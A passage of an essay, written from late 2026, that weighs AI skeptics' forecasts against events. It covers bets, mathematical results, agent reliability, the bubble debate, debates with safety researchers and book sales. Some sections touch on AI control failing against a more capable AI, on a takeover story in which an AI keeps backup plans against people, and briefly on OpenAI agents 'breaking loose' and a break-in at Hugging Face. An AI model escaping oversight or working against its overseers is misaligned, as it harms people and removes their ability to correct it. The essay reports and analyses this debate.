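Marcus did find someone to bet with in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task that no company has attempted if AI could do it at a modest cost (Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*).

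Four of the tasks also appear in the challenge to Musk. No judges have ruled yet, so the last column below is an estimate.

| Task | Wager | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Both | Probably close |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it reliably | Both | Probably done |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Close, but not reliably bug-free |
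| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Both | Probably close |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Musk only | Not shown |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Brundage only | Close |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Brundage only | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Brundage only | Unclear |
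| Write Pulitzer-level books almost without human help | Brundage only | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays almost without human help | Brundage only | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries almost without human help | Brundage only | Arguable, because of mathematics |

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of Brundage's ten tasks by the end of that year. Taylor scored this as correct, and thought AI could perhaps manage the task involving a novel. Progress since then has been fastest in code and mathematics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI has completed very large programming jobs when software can easily check the result, but gives much shorter jobs as the likely limit if the AI has to succeed 90 percent of the time. After a mathematician raised concerns about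 the mathematical task, Marcus and Brundage suggested testing AI on 20 papers from different fields and requiring it to convert all 20.

The odds are less generous to Marcus than they look, because each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins. The winner only chooses where his own money, or his opponent's, goes. In a bet for cash, Brundage would need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17 percent chance (Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

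Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks. If no AI writes a prize-level book or screenplay, he needs all of the other eight. If each of those had an independent 90 percent chance of success, his chance of getting all eight would be 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. So Marcus could win because an AI invented a few facts in obituaries, even if AI had by then transformed mathematics.

Marcus's challenge to Musk is much easier for AI to meet, since any three of the first four tasks would be enough. Metaculus forecasters give AI a 96 percent chance of achieving at least three of Marcus's five tasks before 2030. Marcus may therefore win the bet that Brundage accepted, but he might have lost the one he offered Musk if Musk had not ignored it.

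### Mathematics

Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Two months later, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem.

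Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected something like this. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's dismissal is the clearest mistake in the table, because the forecast came true within about a year.

October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was just as surprising to computer scientists. The hypothesis concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a computer is given *n* statements and a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. It has to decide whether the statements can be made true or false in a way that meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which for 100 statements is more than a million trillion trillion. Most experts believed that the number of steps would grow exponentially with *n* for any method. The computer scientist Lance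 Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had found a faster method and that software had checked the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central idea without human input.

These results refute the idea that AI can only recombine what people have worked out. They leave open Bender and Hanna's claim that language models mean nothing by what they write, but they show why that claim is untestable. If a new and correct proof isn't evidence of meaning, it is hard to think of any text that would be.

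The results are weaker evidence about work in which nobody can quickly check an answer. These books were also never mainly about mathematics. Bender and Hanna were writing about helplines and welfare offices, and Narayanan and Kapoor were most critical of software meant to predict people's futures.

### Predicting people's lives

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for that verdict is the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific competition that the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik ran with colleagues in 2017. The data came from a long-running study in which researchers repeatedly interviewed the families of children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 pieces of information about 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9.

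They had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it faced
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The organisers gave competitors the outcomes for half the families to train their models on, and kept back others for the final test. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning.

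Salganik and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent (1 − √0.8) smaller than the error from guessing the average. The best models were barely better than a simple statistical model that used four pieces of information.

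This is strong evidence because so many teams tried different methods on the same data and all did badly. But 4,242 families is a small number for machine learning, and the methods are now nine years old. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), they concluded that people should expect many such outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some events that shape a teenager's life, for example, haven't happened yet when researchers collect the data.

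Germans Savcisens and colleagues had far more data for a newer study, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023). They trained a model similar to a language model on health and employment records of about six million people in Denmark. Among other things, it predicted who would die within four years. In a group aged 35 to 65, chosen so that half had died, it was right about 78 percent of the time. It was more accurate than older methods, but early death is easier to predict than eviction because age, sex and illness are such strong predictors. In the general population, very few people of that age die within four years, so most of the people such a model flagged would survive.

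Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has therefore held up so far, though it is too early to confirm the word "never". Whether a weak prediction is good enough to use also depends on its purpose. A city could reasonably use one to decide which families to offer extra help, since a mistake wastes a little money, but a mistake does far more damage when a judge uses the prediction to keep somebody in jail.

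### How reliable are AI agents?

Narayanan and Kapoor have also tried to measure the unreliability that Marcus complains of. They worked on this with Stephan Rabanser, a researcher at Princeton, and others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four questions from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill:

- **Consistency**: does the agent behave the same way if it does the same task again?
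- **Robustness**: does it still work when conditions change slightly?
- **Predictability**: can it tell when it is likely to fail?
- **Safety**: how much damage does it do when it fails?

Ordinary test scores don't show these differences. If each attempt is independent, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts has only a 59 percent chance of getting the same task right five times in a row (0.9⁵). That reliability may be fine for drafting emails, where the user can read each draft, but not for paying invoices.

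A Princeton University team tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 runs, according to its submission to an American government inquiry. The agents often behaved differently from one run to the next, and small changes in the wording of a task could make them fail. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that across 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on open-ended tasks.

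The study supports the skeptics' view that a more capable system isn't automatically more dependable. But it first appeared in February 2026, before the year's strongest models came out. In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, and reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, which suggests that the problem persisted at least until the summer.

Chatbots also made mistakes on questions that require no deep reasoning. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) on a test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, including one in ten of ChatGPT's and one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers had partly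 used its interface for developers, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website. A voter could have found the right answer on an official site in a few minutes. Models from the same company could help overturn a central belief of computer science, so success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at another.

Robotaxis also rely on some human backup. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said in 2023 that remote workers were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. Waymo says that its cars request advice from remote workers, for example about a blocked road, but do the driving themselves. Bender and Hanna are right that people support these cars, but a worker who gives occasional advice can look after many cars, whereas a remote driver could replace only one driver at a time. How well the skeptics' description fits a company depends on how often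 its cars request help, and companies publish little about that.

### Is it a bubble?

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. He argued that companies using similar methods and data would find it hard to stay ahead of one another, so competition would push down prices and leave little profit. Talk of an AI bubble became common two years later. Altman used the word "bubble" in August 2025, and an MIT survey reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI trials were failing, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*.

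People who talk about a bubble may mean that customers will stop paying, that share prices will collapse, or that investors will never get their money back, and the evidence is different for each.

Customers have kept paying for AI. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast progress, projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), had bet on whether the market would crash by the end of 2026 (*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*). One sign of a crash would be annual revenue below $400 million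 at Anthropic, but the company was earning more than 160 times that much.

Some share prices did fall sharply. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) pointed out on 13 November 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 29 percent of its value in six months, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had lost 54 percent. He also admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) declared the bubble over and doubted that Anthropic could easily sell its shares in a falling market. He had made a good call in September 2025 when he described Oracle's deal with OpenAI as "peak bubble", and he noted that Oracle had lost about 61 percent since then.

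Anthropic went ahead with its initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 percent above the IPO price that day, although the main American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Marcus had written that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. He was nearly right about the valuation, though wrong about investors' demand for the shares.

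The November fall in share prices is also weak evidence about the technology. Voters had elected opponents of data centres to Congress, which could lower share prices however well AI worked.

The most important and least settled question is whether investors will get their money back. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but that the company lost $42 billion that year. Marcus says none of the leading companies has shown that it can make a lasting profit, and he discounts one profitable quarter at Anthropic because of what he calls heavy subsidies from Musk. A company that sells its product below cost can bring in a lot of revenue and still fail. But growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless, because customers keep coming back and spending more. The financial case for a bubble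 is now mostly about costs and competition, and it would hold even if AI worked very well.

### Almost everyone expected too little

The skeptics weren't the only ones who underestimated AI. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done "pretty well" by expecting whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

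Todd is unusually open about his mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. He had argued earlier that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that progress was fast, but anyone can check the scores. Progress continued to surprise even specialists in 2026. A METR researcher forecast AI's programming ability in mid-January and wrote within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that the forecasts already seemed far too cautious.

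The pattern was less clear in 2025. Forecasters surveyed about that year's progress predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7. Their one large miss was on a test of hacking skill, where they guessed 20 points too low (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*). Taylor found that most of the predictions she collected about 2025 had expected too much, but she notes that her sample leans that way because people who make bold public predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive.

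Most of the skeptical authors advise readers to discount AI companies' promises. Over the period Todd examined, people who discounted those promises heavily made worse predictions about mathematics and programming than people who discounted them a little. The advice worked better for predictions about the economy as a whole. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would predict.

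## What happened when the authors and safety researchers argued directly?

Narayanan and Kapoor have defended their forecast of slow adoption mostly against Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors. Kokotajlo's group published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month "AI as Normal Technology" came out. In it, AI automates programming at a leading company, then AI research as a whole. It reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 and transforms the economy the following year.

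### A first meeting in 2024

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already appeared together on a podcast from the science magazine Undark on 11 November 2024. Borel and Rothschild (2024) asked each of them the question in the episode's title, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* Kokotajlo put the chance at about 20 percent. He also gave a 70 percent chance of some kind of catastrophe and even odds of AGI by the end of 2027.

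Narayanan answered no, saying that people forecasting AGI had been wrong for 70 years. In his view, each new technique improves fast and then levels off, and people always think they are living at a special moment during the fast period. As an example of a limit, he said that language models play chess reasonably well because billions of games are online. If someone changed how the rook moves, a human player would adapt, but he thought a language model was "categorically incapable" of doing so.

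That claim now looks wrong, because the best models of late 2026 can work out the rules of unfamiliar games as they play. The deadline for Kokotajlo's even-odds prediction is still a year away, but by November 2025 he had moved his median estimate to 2030.

Each man also made a concession. Kokotajlo said that if AGI were 15 years away, it would be too early to regulate it. Narayanan said that the effects of AGI would be hard to overstate, though he thought they would depend mainly on how people governed it.

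### Ajeya Cotra on speed limits

In April 2025, the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. They disagree about whether the outside world will slow AI progress. Narayanan thinks that an AI that books travel has to learn from failures on real bookings, and that customers will tolerate only so many failures.

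Cotra replied that skills might transfer from areas where practice is easy to get. After ten million rounds of video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. He said examples of what would change his mind included an AI that learned a practical skill such as wedding planning almost entirely in a laboratory, and a general assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it.

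He didn't think existing models were close. He liked to play rock-paper-scissors with each new one, letting it go first and winning every time. When he asked why he was so good at the game, a model might answer that he could read robot minds. OpenAI's o3-mini did a little better, recognizing that he was choosing moves to beat it, but it still mixed up whose turn it was.

Cotra worried most that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research and put little effort into products, so the public would see few warning signs before a very capable system appeared. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would be little comfort, because the danger comes from the first harmful use, and the most cautious users don't affect when that happens. Narayanan thought this scenario unlikely, but said it would "substantially change my views" to learn that AI companies were letting AI lead teams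 and move large sums of money. By late 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing some research tasks unaided, a step in that direction but well short of what Cotra described.

He was also more open to a pause than his book might suggest. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI successfully guided high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the materials, but he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and no open model was as capable.

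On hacking, he said that a shift in the balance from defenders to attackers would suggest AI had become capable enough that people should consider applying the brakes. He saw no such shift in 2025, but in September 2026 he and Kapoor accepted that AI might plausibly be causing one. By his own test, the case for applying the brakes is now stronger, although they have asked for liability and better control instead.

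### Chess and writing

Kokotajlo and Narayanan met again in Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025), a podcast released on 4 June. Both expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, but Kokotajlo expected major change to be happening out of sight, inside AI companies. He thought automating the economy would take about a year once superintelligence existed, while Narayanan expected change to take decades.

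Narayanan disputed the idea of superintelligence itself. Computers beat people at chess because human players can't calculate enough moves. He thinks most tasks are more like writing, where the limits are knowledge of the world, disagreement about what is good, and how persuasive any text can be. More computing power does little to overcome these limits.

Kokotajlo answered that superintelligence only has to be somewhat better than the best humans at every important mental task, so it could be possible even if AI can't write much better than they do. Narayanan then asked why a small advantage would speed anything up dramatically.

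Kokotajlo's reply was partly about speed. His team estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would make AI research about 25 times faster. For one method behind this figure, they asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. They then treated a company whose AI thinks 30 times faster as one with a thirtieth of the computing power for each unit of thinking, and applied the researchers' answers. If a thirtieth of the computing power made work five times slower, for example, research would go 30 / 5 = 6 times faster. The result therefore depends heavily on the researchers' guesses about a situation they haven't been in.

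He also argued from differences among people. If the best rocket engineers finish in a quarter of the time an ordinary professional needs, it would be a strange coincidence if the human record were also the physical limit. This is a good reason to expect that the best humans can be surpassed to some degree, but it doesn't show by how much.

Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate between their colleagues Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a professional forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*. Kapoor and Kokotajlo later put their cases to a live audience in The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3*.

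Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Kokotajlo's record to support their own view. In 2021 he wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like, and they call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which they say he graciously conceded on a podcast. They take this as a sign that society is harder to predict than technology. The essay's accuracy about technology is also a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously.

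### Who adopts AI first?

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its written answer in the summer of 2025. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six theses from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The two researchers thought safety was a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in a new setting. One hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but then missed two thirds of cases.

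The AI Futures Project objected that these were the most cautious buyers, and that the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Its members had started writing two days after Grok began praising Hitler, and they noticed that millions of people were still asking it for facts. They cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A doctor can use a chatbot without asking anyone, even at a hospital that may need years of meetings to buy a sepsis detector.

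Narayanan and Kapoor noted that by August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

Both sets of figures can be true, because one counts people and the other counts hours. Neither measures what the users gained. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower, and jokes that AI would spread even faster if it were useful. But the study also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

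The argument about danger in *AI 2027* requires only three groups to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their essay, which leaves a large gap in their answer. On AI companies, they replied in September 2025 that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Kokotajlo's group had already suggested that a superintelligence could help its owners persuade officials to cut red tape.

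By late 2026 the economy as a whole had changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but AI companies had handed much of their own work to AI. The change inside AI companies matters more for *AI 2027*, although the slow pace of change in the wider economy matters more to almost everyone else.

### Is control enough without alignment?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can manage AI by auditing it, monitoring it and securing its surroundings, even if nobody can guarantee that a model has good aims. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a polite email has no information about whether the sender is a criminal, so spam filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model that refuses to write suspicious emails.

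The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But it argues that control will fail against a much more capable AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides computer security into two cases. If your enemy is not Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, a good password will probably protect you, and if it is Mossad, nothing will. Intelligence agencies also don't rely on passwords alone, but try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, which is closer to alignment.

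The two comparisons concern different threats. Phishing is a crime that people commit with AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about how to stop it. In the Mossad comparison, the AI itself is the enemy and is assumed to be already far more capable than its guards, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

The two sides moved closer together after that. In the joint statement described below, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that alignment is unsolved and worth funding, and Kokotajlo's group agreed that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan added that controlling more capable agents is also an unsolved problem. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle their disagreement, because ordinary precautions would have stopped those agents, and nobody has tested any precautions on a superintelligence.

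### What both sides signed

The joint statement began as a failed search for disagreement. In July 2025, Kapoor, the *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised not to find any. Carlini wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and it came out on 12 November 2025. Both groups of authors agreed on eleven points:

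1. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future.
3. AI will probably soon match human experts on most existing tests.
4. AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
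5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers are beneficial.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
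11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Second, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years. They don't expect this, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Kokotajlo's group made a concession on timing by moving its forecasts later. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, so the three considered the scenario faster than the most likely course of events.

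Both groups agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after that forecast, an Anthropic model found the central idea for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. Both groups had plainly been too cautious, though one could reply that this was mathematics and not laboratory science. The eleventh point looks wiser after the summer of 2026, when, by Yudkowsky and Soares's account, OpenAI was slow to disclose that its agents were breaking loose.

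### Bender against Bubeck

Emily Bender's main public debate was with an AI developer rather than a safety researcher. On 25 March 2025, she and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI debated whether chatbots understand language or only mimic their training data, at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck was the lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. She added that companies can't hide the relevant data if they want people to believe the claim. That is reasonable, because outsiders can't tell reasoning from memorization unless they know what a model was trained on.

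Bubeck conceded more than Bender did. He agreed that test scores don't show understanding, which he thought people could judge only by questioning a system at length. He also agreed that it is unwise to treat chatbots as human, and said he disliked the term "AI". He ended by calling language models both parrot and spark. Bender closed by urging schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, which she considers worse than nothing.

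Bubeck also said that language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but predicted that people wouldn't accept the results until they fully understood them. The breakthroughs came the following year. Software can now check a proof that hardly anyone understands, so people no longer have to understand a proof before accepting it. The debate hardly touched on whether such systems are dangerous, and a win for either speaker would not have answered that question.

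### Marcus and Becker on Yudkowsky and Soares

Gary Marcus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Times Literary Supplement* in September 2025. He introduced the review in a newsletter post, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, with the advice "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He places the truth somewhere between the views of the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the book the most important of the decade, and *The New York Times*, which compared it to Scientology.

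The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marcus's review at length in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agreed that AI might go rogue, that nobody has solved alignment and that doing so will be very hard. He also thought that superintelligence might come relatively soon and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. Few of the other skeptical authors would agree with those last two points.

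He rejected what he took to be two of the book's premises: that any AI smarter than people will inevitably try to eliminate them, and that people could do nothing to stop it. He pointed out that existing systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz, who admires the book, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be indifferent to people, not malicious. Bostrom's paperclip machine is also dangerous because of its indifference.

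Marcus also accused them of a statistical error, because the AI in the book's story has to succeed at one unlikely thing after another. If a plan has five steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole plan works only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). Mowshowitz answered that the AI in the story keeps backup plans, so it doesn't depend on a single chain of steps. With 20 independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one works is about 47 percent (1 − 0.96875²⁰).

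But the plans would be independent only if people learned nothing from the failures. Marcus expects them to fight back after the first attack, which would make each later plan less likely to work. Mowshowitz doubts that they would unite quickly, or that anyone would switch off the world's data centres at the first sign of trouble. So they disagree mostly about how governments behave in an emergency. Mowshowitz added that this disagreement hardly matters for policy, since a large chance of losing would be reason enough not to build the machine. Marcus wished the book had considered safer kinds of AI instead.

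Becker was far more hostile in his review for *The Atlantic*. He then discussed the book on video with his friend David Karpf, and some of the highlights Karpf lists are insults. The main substantive complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence in the first part of the book, which undermines every argument that relies on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have answered Becker directly. The AI Futures Project had already answered much the same objection from Narayanan and Kapoor.

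### Facts, burdens of proof and words

Evidence will settle some of these disagreements. By the end of 2027, everyone will know whether the world still looks much as it did in 2025. Within about ten years, they should know whether strong AGI arrived without long practice in the real world, which Narayanan says would refute him. Evidence could also show whether monitoring can control a system much more capable than those overseeing it, but waiting to find out is dangerous.

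Other disagreements are about what people should do before they know whether the danger is real. Narayanan told Cotra that people who warn of a danger need to identify something measurable that is getting steadily worse. Otherwise, he said, their argument has the same structure as one for expensive precautions against aliens who might land tomorrow. He and Kapoor also think a government loses legitimacy if it restricts people's freedom because of a danger that reasonable people doubt.

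The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some commentators thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to act on because the virus had not yet spread everywhere. It argues that people who are very uncertain shouldn't act as if they were sure of safety. It also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a double standard, since they take seriously the risk that AI will erode social trust, which nobody can calculate either. The accusation is fair when applied to which risks they worry about, but Narayanan and Kapoor's stricter standard is for restrictions. That helps explain why the two groups could agree on audits and transparency, which restrict companies relatively little, and why a halt to AI development isn't among their eleven points.

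The rest of the dispute is about words. Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence isn't well defined and can't be measured on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replies by citing a 2017 spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by either measure.

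The joke is an effective reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. It is less effective against the claim that a machine could be brilliant at some things and poor at others, as today's models are. When Kokotajlo defined superintelligence in June 2025 as being at least slightly better than the best humans at everything important, Narayanan stopped disputing the word and asked what a slight advantage could do. Bender and Bubeck never got past disputing the word "understanding". She uses it to mean a link between words and what a speaker intends, while he said it was "in the eye of the beholder". No experiment can show which of them is using the word correctly.

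## How did the books sell, and how were they reviewed?

The skeptics and the safety advocates both wrote their books for general readers. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so it is hard to know how many people bought them. The available evidence suggests that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller with modest sales. *AI Snake Oil* may have sold about as many copies in its first week without appearing on a major list.

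### What a bestseller list measures

A bestseller list ranks one week's sales. A book can make the list by selling several thousand copies in one week and few afterwards, while a book that sells steadily for years may never appear. The lists also differ in which shops they cover and how they count bulk orders.

Publishers Weekly (2025), a trade magazine, ranks books using data from bookstores, wholesalers and distributors. The data comes from BookScan, a subscription service that tracks print sales, so the public usually sees figures only for the top sellers. The Indie list uses reports from hundreds of independent bookstores, according to Authorlink's *The Indie Bestsellers List* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Elizabeth Gilbert's memoir *All the Way to the River* was first on the Indie list but fourth at Publishers Weekly. Publishers also use "bestseller" loosely, sometimes for a book that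 briefly led a small category on a shopping site.

### How many copies did the doom book sell?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* debuted at number 8 on *The New York Times*' hardcover nonfiction list of 5 October 2025, according to an unofficial archive, The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). A LessWrong post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, puts it seventh on the newspaper's combined list of printed books and e-books. It ranked only 13th in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025).

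The difference comes almost entirely from what each list counts as nonfiction. Five of the 12 books ranked above the book on the *Publishers Weekly* list were about self-help, diet or cookery, which the *Times* ranks separately. Without those five, it would have been eighth on both hardcover lists.

No exact sales figure is public, but the BookScan numbers in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) set an upper limit. David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth in the week that Yudkowsky and Soares's book was 13th. By the end of the following week, McCullough's book had sold 15,205 copies, 5,988 of them in that second week. It had therefore sold 15,205 − 5,988 = 9,217 copies before then, and Yudkowsky and Soares must have sold fewer in their first week. In their second week they were outside the top 25, where the last book sold 3,694. Their American hardcover sales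 over the two weeks, as BookScan counted them, were therefore below

9,217 + 3,694 = 12,911 copies.

The true total was higher, because this figure excludes e-books, audiobooks and sales abroad, but it was still small compared with sales of the biggest sellers. Kamala Harris's new book sold 170,124 copies in its first week, and Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory* sold more than 2.8 million in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose Slightly in 2025*.

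The LessWrong post adds that the authors and "a large part of this community tried really hard" to get the book onto the list. Supporters who all buy a book in its first week can raise its rank even if few other people have heard of it.

Sales are a poor measure of the book's influence, though. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, never expected to make money from it. MIRI (2025) reports that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, but that millions of people have watched interviews with the authors and that members of Congress told the institute the book had affected their thinking. These claims come from a fundraising appeal, so MIRI had reason to stress its successes. Still, far more people probably heard the argument in an interview than read it in the book.

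### Is *AI Snake Oil* a bestseller?

The common description of *AI Snake Oil* as a bestseller has no clear source. Searches did not find the book on any major bestseller list. The word does not appear on its Princeton University Press page, where a publisher would be expected to advertise it, or in the description of the book in Princeton University's *Bio — Arvind Narayanan*.

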